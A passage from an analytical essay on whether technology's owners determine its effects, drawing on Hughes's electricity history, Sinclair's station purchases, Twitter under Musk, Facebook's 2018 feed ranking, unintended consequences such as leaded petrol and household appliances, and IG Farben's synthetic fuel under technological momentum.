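Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply from 1880 to 1930, provides a variant of the test by comparing Berlin, Chicago and London. Similar equipment came under different political control in different cities, though no single system changed hands. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* summarises the results. Berlin and Chicago each built a few large power stations in the city centre, while London had many small ones across the metropolitan area. Hughes attributed the differences to the powers of local government, cultural attitudes and the interests of large potential customers. He also thought the lack of a large, rational system held back London's industry, while Chicago's industrial output grew rapidly.

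The comparison counts against determinism. If the equipment alone had determined how it was arranged, the three cities should have ended up with much the same system. Hughes found other choices with no single technical answer, including the one between direct and alternating current, and he thought engineers could probably have made the losing option work.

Hughes's comparison gives less support to the ownership view, because the main difference he stresses is political. Suppose two companies each want to build one huge power station, but one needs permission from a single city government and the other from a dozen local authorities. They may end up with very different systems although their aims are identical. Contrary to the ownership view, a change in the law would do more for the second company's customers than a change of owner. Berlin and Chicago are also evidence against the view that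 political control explains everything, because they had similar systems under different governments.

Three cities are too few to separate the effect of local government from the effects of attitudes and customers. The effect of the systems' layouts on industry and each city's prosperity is even harder to establish, because Chicago was growing fast for many reasons, and a factory owner choosing where to build would have considered railways, land and wages as well as electricity. The layouts are still solid evidence that the same technology can take several forms.

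### Sinclair's purchase of local television stations

A sale of American television stations allows a much cleaner test. On 1 September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned many local stations and had a reputation as conservative, finished buying the Bonten Media Group. Ten of the stations it bought, in seven local markets, produced their own news. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) compared the news on these stations with the news on rival stations in the same markets, before and after the sale.

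Martin and McCrain collected transcripts of weekday news from June to December 2017 and divided them into segments of two and a half minutes. A statistical model sorted the words into fifteen topics, of which three concerned national politics and two concerned local politics. They then subtracted the change in coverage at each acquired station's rivals from the change at the station itself, to remove the effect of events that influenced the news everywhere, such as a scandal in Washington. National politics fell by a little over one percentage point of airtime at the rivals and rose by nearly two points at the acquired stations. The sale therefore increased national coverage by about three points, or a quarter of what the average station gave to national politics. Local politics lost about 1.5 points.

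The slant of the news also changed. Martin and McCrain compared the phrases in segments on national politics with the phrases that members of Congress use. Relative to their rivals, the acquired stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical station's distance from the average. That is a small distance by the standards of Congress, but local stations differ little from one another. On these estimates, the rivals' language moved left that autumn and the acquired stations' language hardly moved. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the acquired stations would also have moved left under their old owner, which is reasonable because the two groups had followed nearly parallel trends until the sale.

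Sinclair does not seem to have picked stations with conservative audiences. The acquired stations leaned slightly to the left of their rivals before the sale, and Sinclair's stations in general are not in more Republican areas than other companies' stations. After the change, the acquired stations' news programmes lost about 600 households each, too few to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. The losses may grow, because three months is a short time for viewers to notice a change and switch channels, and Sinclair's older stations draw about 7,000 fewer households than their rivals in the same markets.

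#### Cost or politics

The study is strong evidence that the owner mattered, but Sinclair's political aims are only one possible reason. A chain of stations has a reason to favor national news whatever its politics, because one studio can make a segment about Washington for every station, while a report on a school board is useful in only one market. Martin and McCrain found signs of this motive. Sinclair increased coverage of foreign policy and of the scandals around President Trump by similar amounts, although a purely partisan owner might have preferred to play down the scandals. It did not increase coverage of crime, which tends to help conservatives but needs local reporters.

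Saving money explains why the news became more national but not why it moved to the right, since a left-leaning segment would have been just as cheap to copy. Sinclair's own statements suggest a political aim. In slides on the company's bias, Miho (2023) quotes its chief executive, David Smith, telling *Adweek* that Fox News had shown that people want "a different level of truth" and asking why nobody should offer it locally. The accompanying paper by Miho (2023) describes how Sinclair sends its stations short commentaries and scripts and tells staff to work them into the local news, whatever the politics of the area. Smith presented this as giving people what they want, which is hard to reconcile with the viewing figures.

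*Media Consolidation*, a later study of several groups that bought stations, found that the purchases had large effects on how local the coverage was, but that some groups made it more local and others less. This is evidence that the particular owner mattered, because if the economics of owning a chain explained the whole change, every group should have made its stations' news less local. It doesn't prove that the owners' beliefs made the difference, since the groups may also have had different business reasons.

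Martin and McCrain measured what the stations broadcast and how many people watched, but not what viewers came to believe. They expect viewers to learn less about local officials, and other research makes this plausible. But there is strong evidence for only the first three premises of the ownership view: Sinclair had an aim, it could act on it, and the stations broadcast what it wanted. The effect on society is inferred from these premises.

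### Twitter under Elon Musk

Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter on 27 October 2022 and later renamed it X. He had promised to restrict users' posts less and to remove automated spam accounts. Most of the workforce soon resigned or was laid off, and the company disbanded the council that advised it on moderation. Many users also left.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, measured hate speech in English from January 2022 to June 2023, when Musk stepped down as chief executive. They sampled posts from random five-minute intervals and kept those that contained a slur from a fixed list and were rated highly toxic by an automated classifier. They read 100 of these posts and found that 91 were clearly hateful. The average number of hate posts per week rose by about 50 per cent after Musk's purchase, while ordinary posts rose by only 8 per cent. Posts with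 transphobic slurs increased the most, by about 260 per cent. The busiest week coincided with a row over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman, but excluding it still left an overall increase of 44 per cent.

An earlier study found that hate speech roughly doubled just after the purchase. Hickey and colleagues attribute their lower figure mainly to removing one common insult from the list, because people often used it without attacking any particular group. They also covered a much longer period, which makes the result more robust, according to expert commentary from Science Media Centre Spain.

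The increase did not match what Musk said he wanted. His company's policy was to let people post more freely while showing hateful posts to fewer users, and he claimed that views of hate speech were falling. Hickey and colleagues had no figures for views before the purchase, so they used likes, which in later data correlated fairly well with views. Total likes on hate posts rose by 70 per cent, mostly because there were more such posts, though the average hate post also received slightly more likes. If the company was limiting the reach of these posts, it did not do so enough to offset the increase in their number.

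The study also doesn't show that Musk's decisions caused the increase, as Hickey and colleagues acknowledge. They had no comparison platform, and a congressional election took place soon after the sale. A bigger problem is that hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected him to allow it. If so, his announced aims affected Twitter before he owned or controlled it, by changing how users behaved rather than by changing the software.

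Musk was also clear about spam, writing in April 2022, "We will defeat the spam bots or die trying." Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that posted the same hashtags, shared the same posts or were active at the same moments, and found no significant fall in their activity. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies, which often contain spam, had been declining before the purchase and increased after it. Musk had a settled aim that few people would oppose, but he did not achieve it. The amount of spam also depends on what spammers do, and he does not control them.

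#### The feed

X also has an algorithm that selects and orders the posts in a user's feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested its influence without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Participants kept to their feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

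Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. They cannot rule out that people who choose different feeds also react differently.

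This experiment changed the feed but kept the owner the same, so it cannot show whether Musk turned Twitter to the right. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment, conducted under the previous owners with about two million users, in which the algorithm already amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. The two experiments measured different things, so comparing them cannot show whether this tilt grew after the sale.

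This continuity may be partly due to an interest both owners shared, since the business benefits when people spend time on the site. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based feed amplified partisan posts and hostility towards political opponents. The shared interest in engagement would explain a more divisive feed under either owner, but not one that leans right. The experiment on X also took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump, and the company can change the algorithm at any time. His political aims may have had more influence on the feed since then.

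### Content, gains and the organisation of work

These cases only partly support the expectation that a change of owner affects content and gains more readily than it affects the organisation of work. Content changed quickly at the Sinclair stations. Twitter's content changed around the time of the sale, but its feed already tilted to the right before then. The evidence on gains is thin, because only in the Soviet case did the recipients of the profits clearly change, and that change came from abolishing private ownership rather than replacing one owner with another.

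The expectation is more clearly wrong about working conditions. Soviet factories kept Taylor's methods, but working conditions changed within months at both American companies. According to press reports that Martin and McCrain cite, Sinclair replaces managers soon after buying a station and rewrites contracts so that leaving becomes expensive, and some experienced newsreaders resigned when it required their stations to produce partisan material. Twitter lost most of its staff. Engels could correctly reply that a newsroom still has to be ready when the programme starts, whoever owns it, but a shared timetable is a small part of what people mean by working conditions.

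A better guess is that owners can quickly change whatever their employees can do on command, such as which segments to broadcast or which posts to delete. They have much less success when the result depends on outsiders, as when Sinclair needed people to watch or Musk needed spammers to stop. Magnitogorsk does not fit this pattern. The Soviet state could give orders to everyone on the site, but in 1938 the steelworks had still reached less than half of its goal.

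## Effects that owners did not intend

Premise 4 of the ownership view is that a technology's effects on society follow mainly from its owners' direction. It can be false even if the first three premises are true, because a machine may do exactly what its owners want while its buyers use it for something else. The American philosopher Don Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, called it a fallacy to think that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. He adapted the term "designer fallacy" from the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the mistake of treating an author's intention as the meaning of a poem.

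In 1878, Thomas Edison listed the likely uses of his phonograph, putting dictating letters first and music fourth. He controlled the invention and had the chance to direct it, but music became its main use. Design still limited what people could do with the phonograph, and some designers correctly predict how people will use their inventions. Ihde objects to inferring a technology's use from its intended purpose alone.

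### The telephone

The owners of the early American telephone network misjudged its use for decades. *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (Fischer, 1990), a history of the industry's advertising, reports that promoters assumed the telephone would serve the same purposes as the telegraph, from which it descended. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, advertisements recommended the telephone for sending news, ordering groceries and dealing with urgent business, and the companies complained about frivolous calls and told customers to be businesslike. The series adds that in 1909 a manager in Seattle listened in on a sample of residential calls, classed 30 per cent of them as idle gossip, and wanted to reduce it.

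Customers kept chatting, and in the 1920s the companies began to sell the telephone as a way to keep in touch. Claude Fischer credits consumers alone for this change. According to a *Book Review* of his later history, *America Calling*, the book's main theme is that consumers ultimately decide which uses of a technology prevail.

The telephone companies may have been hostile to gossip for financial reasons, whatever they thought a telephone was for. Many customers paid a flat monthly charge for local calls, so a long chat occupied a line without bringing in more money. But the companies charged for long-distance calls by the minute and were slow to advertise sociable calls there too, even though long chats made them money. This suggests that they really had misunderstood their own product. The flat charge also weakens the claim that consumers alone turned the telephone to social use, since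 it let them gossip locally at no extra charge.

### Why people fail to foresee effects

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king tells the inventor of writing that the discoverer of an art is not the best judge of the good or harm it will do. Santa Clara University's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* extends this to designers in general and notes that, awkwardly, people still have to ask them what a new system is likely to do.

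The sociologist Robert K. Merton identified five sources of unanticipated effects in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936). He wrote about human action in general, but each source has examples in technology.

The first is ignorance. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, developed a chlorofluorocarbon refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in earlier refrigerators. Nobody knew enough about the upper atmosphere to predict that such gases would destroy ozone until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked it out in 1974. *Unintended Consequences*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Henry Pollack counts the ozone hole among humanity's "inadvertent experiments". A more conscientious company would not have prevented the damage, and might have adopted the refrigerant even faster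 because it seemed safer. Developers of AI models face a similar gap in knowledge when a model behaves in ways they never intended.

Merton's second source is error. He thought people often wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. The telephone promoters who reasoned from the telegraph made this mistake.

He called the third the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other consequences. Midgley had also discovered, in 1921, that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and its partners sold leaded petrol even though public-health scientists were warning by 1925 that exhaust would spread lead through the cities. The companies wanted smoother engines and profits, and did not want to poison anyone. But the historian William Kovarik has argued that General Motors' engineers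 knew alcohol would also stop knocking, and that the company favoured lead partly because the additive could be patented. If he is right, the poisoning was unintended but still depended on what the owners wanted.

The fourth source is basic values. People who regard an action as a duty may refuse to consider its consequences. In 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive at Facebook, wrote in an internal memo that anything that connected more people was "de facto good", even if someone died in a terrorist attack coordinated on the company's tools. After BuzzFeed published the memo in 2018, he said he had never agreed with it and had meant to provoke discussion. The memo illustrates the attitude Merton meant, whether or not Bosworth held it.

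Merton's last source of unintended effects is prediction itself, because people who hear a prediction may act in ways that make it false. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Sceptics reply that little also went wrong in countries that spent much less, so the original warnings may have been exaggerated as well as self-defeating.

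Two of the causes on Merton's list, ignorance and error, count against the ownership view, because owners with different aims would usually have known no more. But the list also includes immediate interest and basic values, which are facts about what the owners want, so different owners might well have paid attention to the consequences that these owners ignored.

### Appliances and the hours of housework

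Household appliances are a good case for measuring an unintended effect because researchers have asked people to record their housework since the 1920s. Manufacturers promised that electric appliances would save labour. In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared surveys and found that women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the mid-1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, even though washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators had spread through American homes in between.

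In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains this partly by pointing out that the machines replaced other people's work. The number of household servants per thousand Americans fell from 98.9 in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920. In comfortable homes, the wife now vacuumed floors that a maid had once swept. Many families, including some poor ones, had also sent out their washing or hired a laundress. Once they had bought a washing machine, it seemed cheaper for the wife to do the laundry unpaid.

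The other part is that standards rose. Families had once beaten their rugs outside twice a year, but with a vacuum cleaner they cleaned them every week, and some every day. People changed their sheets and underwear more often. By the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, so if it still took about six hours in the 1980s, the time per pound had fallen by roughly nine-tenths without saving the housewife any time. She did gain comfort, however. Cowan insists that the machines removed drudgery, and that nobody who has washed a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to go back.

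Cowan also counts the car as a household appliance. As more women learned to drive, shops could stop delivering and doctors could stop making house calls. A time-use expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

#### Later estimates

Later researchers have revised Vanek's result. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey linked old diary studies of particular groups to modern surveys to estimate an average for the whole population. She found that prime-age women's housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another twelve by 2005. Men's housework rose by about thirteen hours a week over the century. The average time spent on housework across the whole population increased slightly.

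This is compatible with much of what Vanek found, because she was writing about housewives and Ramey about women in general. Women with jobs do less housework, so the average for all women falls as more of them take jobs, even if housewives' hours stay the same. Jonathan Gershuny and Teresa Harms challenge Vanek more directly in *Housework now takes much less time* (2016). She had relied on published tables from diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected from homemakers between 1924 and 1932. Gershuny and Harms analysed many of the original diaries, which had survived in the National Archives, alongside recent ones, and concluded that the evidence refutes her claim that housework time had not declined.

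The popular claim that appliances saved no time at all therefore looks wrong. A weaker claim, that they saved less time than one might expect, still holds. Six hours a week is a small saving for the period when automatic washing machines replaced washboards, and the larger fall that Ramey found came later, when married women were taking jobs. Cowan thinks that most of these women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances let them do both housework and paid work without ruining their health.

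The manufacturers foresaw part of this. General Electric advertised in 1918 that a vacuum cleaner was better than a maid because it didn't quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages, so the company expected some wives to take over the maid's work. But it did not control the immigration laws that made servants scarce in the 1920s, or people's ideas about how often to change a shirt. A manufacturer that wanted to give housewives more leisure would probably have sold much the same machines, with much the same result. It might have helped them more by selling washing machines to commercial laundries, if families had been willing to keep paying for the service.

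### Unforeseen, accepted and kept effects

Merton chose the word "unanticipated" deliberately, but later writers, and eventually Merton himself, used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing. Frank de Zwart of Leiden University objected to this in 2015, arguing that people often act despite anticipating effects they do not want, and that policymakers foresee more than social scientists recognise. *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) proposes a modified version of de Zwart's framework for analysing policy.

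De Zwart distinguishes *unforeseen* effects, such as the damage to the ozone layer, from *accepted* ones, which the owners expected but did not intend. The developers of the tomato harvester did not mean to harm small growers, but they may or may not have expected the machine to drive those growers out of business.

An effect can also change category when owners don't foresee it but later discover it and decide to let it continue. These *kept* effects matter most for the ownership view, and Facebook provides a well-documented example.

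#### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Facebook through shares with extra votes, announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. Users would see fewer videos and articles that people look at passively. He said he expected them to spend less time on the site and that the time would be better spent.

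Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz explained how the change worked in *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. The system gave posts points for the interactions they were likely to attract. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. According to the documents, staff had also been worried that users were commenting and posting less, which suggested a second motive for the change.

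Angry posts attract many comments. Facebook's data scientists warned that the new ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on political content and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had become more negative in order to be seen. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent.

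One of several remedies staff proposed was to stop boosting posts that the system predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020. But according to an internal account of a discussion with Zuckerberg, he did not want to extend the remedy if it significantly reduced the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase. The company said in its defence that any ranking system can promote some harmful content, and that political division was much older than Facebook.

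Facebook could evidently have corrected at least part of the problem without sacrificing much. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that the company had reduced the value of the angry emoji in stages, and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and violent content, and were as active as before.

It is harder to show that the ranking changed society. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company Meta, removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not measurably change. A three-month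 experiment on a few thousand people cannot rule out slower effects, and it did not test effects on the politicians who write the posts, which are the subject of the Polish party's estimate.

#### How far kept effects rescue the view

If Zuckerberg wanted the opposite of an angrier feed in January 2018, as he says, his aims then do not explain why the feed became angrier, but his aims in 2020 partly explain why it stayed that way. An owner who cared less about the number of interactions could have applied the remedy to every subject, so the continued anger passes the counterfactual test even though Zuckerberg never intended it. Premise 4 can therefore hold even when an effect began by accident.

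This defence explains why an effect continues but not how it started, and it applies only if the owners knew about the effect and could have stopped it. By the time they learn of it, they may have less power to stop it, a difficulty known as Collingridge's dilemma. Chlorofluorocarbons stay in the atmosphere for decades, so a manufacturer that stopped making them in 1974 could do nothing about the gas it had already sold.

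Owners may also have a selfish reason to correct a harm. *Unintended Consequences* notes the sociologist Ulrich Beck's 1986 argument that unintended harms come back like boomerangs. An owner who breathes the same air as everyone else has some interest in cleaning it, whatever his character. But the makers of leaded petrol lived in the United States, and it stayed on sale there for decades after the first warnings.

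When owners keep an unintended effect that people welcome, they may get credit for something they resisted. Comparing telephone companies' advertisements with their customers' habits in 1930 would have shown a good match between aim and effect, largely because the companies had copied their customers.

### Intention and responsibility

People often describe harmful side effects as deliberate, so it is hard to use public opinion as evidence of what owners intended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in "Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language" (2003). He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about the chairman of a company. Half of them read that a vice-president tells the chairman a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants as much profit as he can get,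 and he orders the programme to start. The other half read a version in which the programme will help the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent.

Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. His aim was the same in both stories. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry in 2018 among several thousand people in many countries.

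Philosophers disagree much more about what the result means than about the result itself. Knobe took it as evidence that people rely partly on moral judgements to decide whether an action is intentional. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman replied in 2004 that the participants wanted to blame the chairman, and that saying he did it intentionally is the ordinary way to blame someone. If they are right, people's concept of intention may have no moral element.

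Edouard Machery proposed in 2008 that people regard a harm as a cost, and think that anyone who knowingly incurs a cost to get something incurs it intentionally. In his experiment, a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie a shop sells. If the cashier mentions that its price has gone up by a dollar, nearly everyone says that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If the cashier mentions that it comes in a free commemorative cup, fewer than half say that he got the cup intentionally. Since there is nothing immoral about paying a dollar, morality cannot be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because most people consider harm to the environment worse than paying an extra dollar for a smoothie.

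If an intention is what an owner aims at, the chairman intended neither the harm nor the benefit. But a chairman who cared about the environment would have rejected the harmful programme and still approved the helpful one, so only the harm depended on his indifference. Knobe's participants may have been responding partly to this difference. It also means that a harm nobody wanted can be strong evidence for the ownership view.

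The law holds people responsible for some harms they did not set out to cause. In English criminal law, since the House of Lords decided the Woollin case in 1998, a jury may find that someone intended a death or serious injury if he knew it was virtually certain to follow from his action. Negligence covers people who should have foreseen a harm and didn't. A manufacturer can be liable for an injury caused by a defective product even without proof of negligence. The Supreme Court of California held this in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop tool and hit the man using it on the forehead.

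Courts have practical reasons for such rules. A company can test its products and insure itself more easily than a customer can, whatever its aims. Responsibility can also change while the cause stays the same. Facebook became more responsible for its angrier feed when its researchers reported the problem, although the ranking system had not changed.

### What evidence a claim of unintended effect needs

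Stories about unintended effects are popular partly because they are useful in arguments. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state, and found that opponents repeatedly claimed a reform would produce the opposite of its intended effect. He called this the perversity thesis. Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire, but he thought this happened much less often than opponents claimed. He also complained that people had come to associate unintended effects with bad ones, although many are harmless or welcome.

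In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and put pedestrians at risk. The argument is plausible and easy to use against other regulations. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested it for seat belts in 2003 by comparing American states, which had made them compulsory at different times. They found that the laws saved lives, though fewer than the government had predicted, and saw no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

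Critics of technology use the same form of argument. Ivan Illich argued in the 1970s that technologies become counterproductive beyond a threshold, creating new problems as they solve old ones. He calculated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the time spent earning the money for it, to travel 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. The calculation shows that cars are expensive, but not that they made people slower. To show that, Illich would have had to do the same calculation for reaching those places without a car.

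Showing that a technology had an unintended effect requires evidence of what its owners intended and evidence that the technology caused the effect. The evidence of intentions should date from before anyone knew the result, because afterwards owners have reason to say that they intended every benefit and no harm. The old telephone advertisements are good evidence because they meet this condition. Zuckerberg's announcement also came before the results were known, but it was a public statement, and the internal worries about falling activity suggest that it was an incomplete account of the aims.

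The causal claim requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Vanek compared two periods and could not separate the effect of the machines from that of the disappearance of servants. Even the trend looked different when other researchers re-examined the diaries. Cohen and Einav could make a better comparison because states adopted their laws at different times.

Anyone who says that an owner accepted or kept an effect also needs to know when the owner learned of it and what the owner would have lost by stopping it. The public has much of this information about Facebook only because an employee copied company records. Most companies keep such records private unless a court orders disclosure.

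## Technological momentum

Premise 2 of the ownership view, that owners can act on their aims, may be true when a technology is new and false thirty years later. Thomas Hughes's comparison of electricity in three cities showed how much local politics could shape a young technology. He also studied why technologies become harder to redirect as they grow, a tendency he called technological momentum.

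### Hughes's thesis

Hughes studied whole systems rather than single machines. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes an electricity system as including turbines, dynamos and high-voltage grids, along with the utility's managers, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. *The Technological Infrastructure of Science* quotes an earlier essay in which he also included books, articles and research programmes. These parts depend on one another. For example, a power company that wants to change the frequency of its current has to consider the motors in its customers' factories.

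A change to one part of a system often causes problems in another, which inventors then try to solve. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed the magnetic compass. The errors mattered more as naval guns fired further. By the First World War, Elmer Sperry and others had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation instead of magnetism. Hughes called a part that lags behind the rest a "reverse salient", after a bulge in a military front. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, he called inventions that correct these weaknesses conservative, because they help a system continue on its course. Large companies tend to favour them. One corporation encouraged an inventor Hughes knew to leave its staff and paid for his new workshop, so that its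 bureaucracy would not hold him back.

In *Networks of Power*, Hughes compared a mature system to a moving mass. The mass consists of machines and structures, together with the companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools attached to them. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his remark that such systems "have a perceptible rate of growth or velocity". The systems also have a direction, because the people in them have goals.

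Thomas Hughes's essay "Technological Momentum" (1994) lists what gives a system momentum, including acquired skills, special-purpose machines, enormous structures and bureaucracy. One of his examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the US government started building during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, so another use had to be found for it. Politicians argued for years about what that should be, and in 1933 the dam became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency.

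The 1994 essay places momentum between determinism and social construction. Hughes thought that social construction describes young systems better and that determinism becomes more plausible as systems mature, but he did not think mature systems were beyond control. He argued that American carmakers turned to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970 because many parts of their system came under pressure at once. But *Momentum*, a short essay on the concept, argues the opposite, that the industry's commitment to large vehicles led it into a dead end. A theory that can explain both outcomes is hard to test. Hughes gave no way to measure a system's mass or velocity, so it is tempting to infer its momentum from whatever happened next.

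If he is right, owners' aims matter most at the beginning, and a later owner with full legal control may be able to change very little.

### Petrol from coal

Hughes first presented the idea in a 1969 article on how the German chemical industry came to make petrol from coal. Before the First World War, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had developed a process for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. The chemical company BASF used the process to make fertiliser and, during the war, explosives. According to Krammer (1978) in *Fueling the Third Reich*, this work later helped chemists make petrol because they could produce hydrogen from coal cheaply and in large quantities, knew how to run industrial plants at high pressure, and understood catalysts, which speed up a reaction but remain unchanged.

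Friedrich Bergius, who invented the petrol process, had worked on ammonia in Haber's laboratory. According to Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, Bergius adopted the design of Haber's pressure vessel, and by 1910 he was working at 300 atmospheres and up to 450°C. In 1912 and 1913 he developed a way to turn coal into liquid fuel by adding hydrogen (hydrogenation). In 1925 BASF joined other companies to form IG Farben, with Bosch in charge. The new company bought Bergius's patents and built a hydrogenation plant at Leuna, where BASF already had a huge ammonia works.

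Hughes saw momentum in this decision. Engineers who had mastered high-pressure chemistry looked for more uses for it, and after ammonia and methanol they turned to petrol. The project also made commercial sense in the mid-1920s, because many experts expected oil to run short and the number of cars kept rising. IG Farben's researchers had made progress as well. Stranges, in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, singles out Matthias Pier's sulphur-resistant catalysts.

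Then new oil fields and the Depression lowered the price of oil, and petrol from Leuna could not compete. In testimony from the Nuremberg trial of the company's managers, reproduced by the Mazal Library, a witness recalled telling a Nazi official, Gottfried Feder, that Leuna had to limit its output to 100,000 tons for financial reasons. The company looked for political help. Nazi newspapers had attacked the petrol programme, so in 1932 two of the company's men, Heinrich Bütefisch and Heinrich Gattineau, went to see Hitler. According to another part of the Mazal Library record, he assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme. Krammer reports that the company also negotiated with the government of Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, for guarantees against losses.

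IG Farben reached an agreement with Hitler's government on 14 December 1933. The state guaranteed a price and a market for ten years, and the company agreed to expand fuel production to 350,000 tons a year and hand over substantial excess profits. A witness told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the government obviously wanted to save foreign currency. The fuel later did far more than save currency. German History in Documents and Images puts synthetic fuel at about half of Germany's petroleum needs between 1940 and 1944, and the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works with keeping the country in the war.

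#### Momentum or calculation

Hughes thought the company's commitment to hydrogenation helped draw it into the agreement. Peter Hayes revised this account in his book *Industry and Ideology* (1987), which gives more weight to the directors' commercial calculations. They had already paid for Leuna, could not get the money back by closing it, and wanted someone to cover the losses. In *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, Hayes calls Hughes's article "excellent and path-breaking" but says his own 1987 book supersedes it.

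An invented example shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose petrol from a new plant costs 30 pfennigs a litre, of which 12 repay the cost of building the plant. If the market price falls to 20, no outsider will build one. But a company that already has a plant will keep running it, because each litre sells for 20 pfennigs and costs only another 18 to make. If the price falls to 15, the company loses 3 pfennigs a litre, but it may still keep the plant open if closing is expensive or if a government might make up the difference. The company is making a sensible calculation at each step and still behaving as Hughes would predict.

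The two explanations would differ if the company had pressed on when its own figures showed that it should stop. Its limit on Leuna's output suggests that it paid attention to the figures, which supports Hayes. The talks with Schleicher also support him, because they suggest that the company would have accepted a guarantee from almost any government. *Twenty-Five Years at the Leuna Works*, a company publication that the Nuernberg Military Tribunal translated in part, attributes the haste of those years to "historic compulsion". This is weak evidence of momentum, because a company celebrating its own works has good reason to credit destiny rather than a subsidy. Hayes also cites evidence that IG Farben had not recovered its costs by 1945. This shows that the project turned out badly, though the directors of 1933 may still have made a reasonable bet. Hughes's account better explains why they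 had to make that bet, since a company without Leuna would have had no losses to cover.

Historians disagree about how free the company was to refuse. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms a choice of terms. Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, replies that firms also feared expropriation and new state-backed competitors. In 1934, for example, the government forced brown-coal companies to fund a new fuel producer, Brabag. That was too late to explain the agreement of December 1933, so Hayes's objection applies better to the company's later choices.

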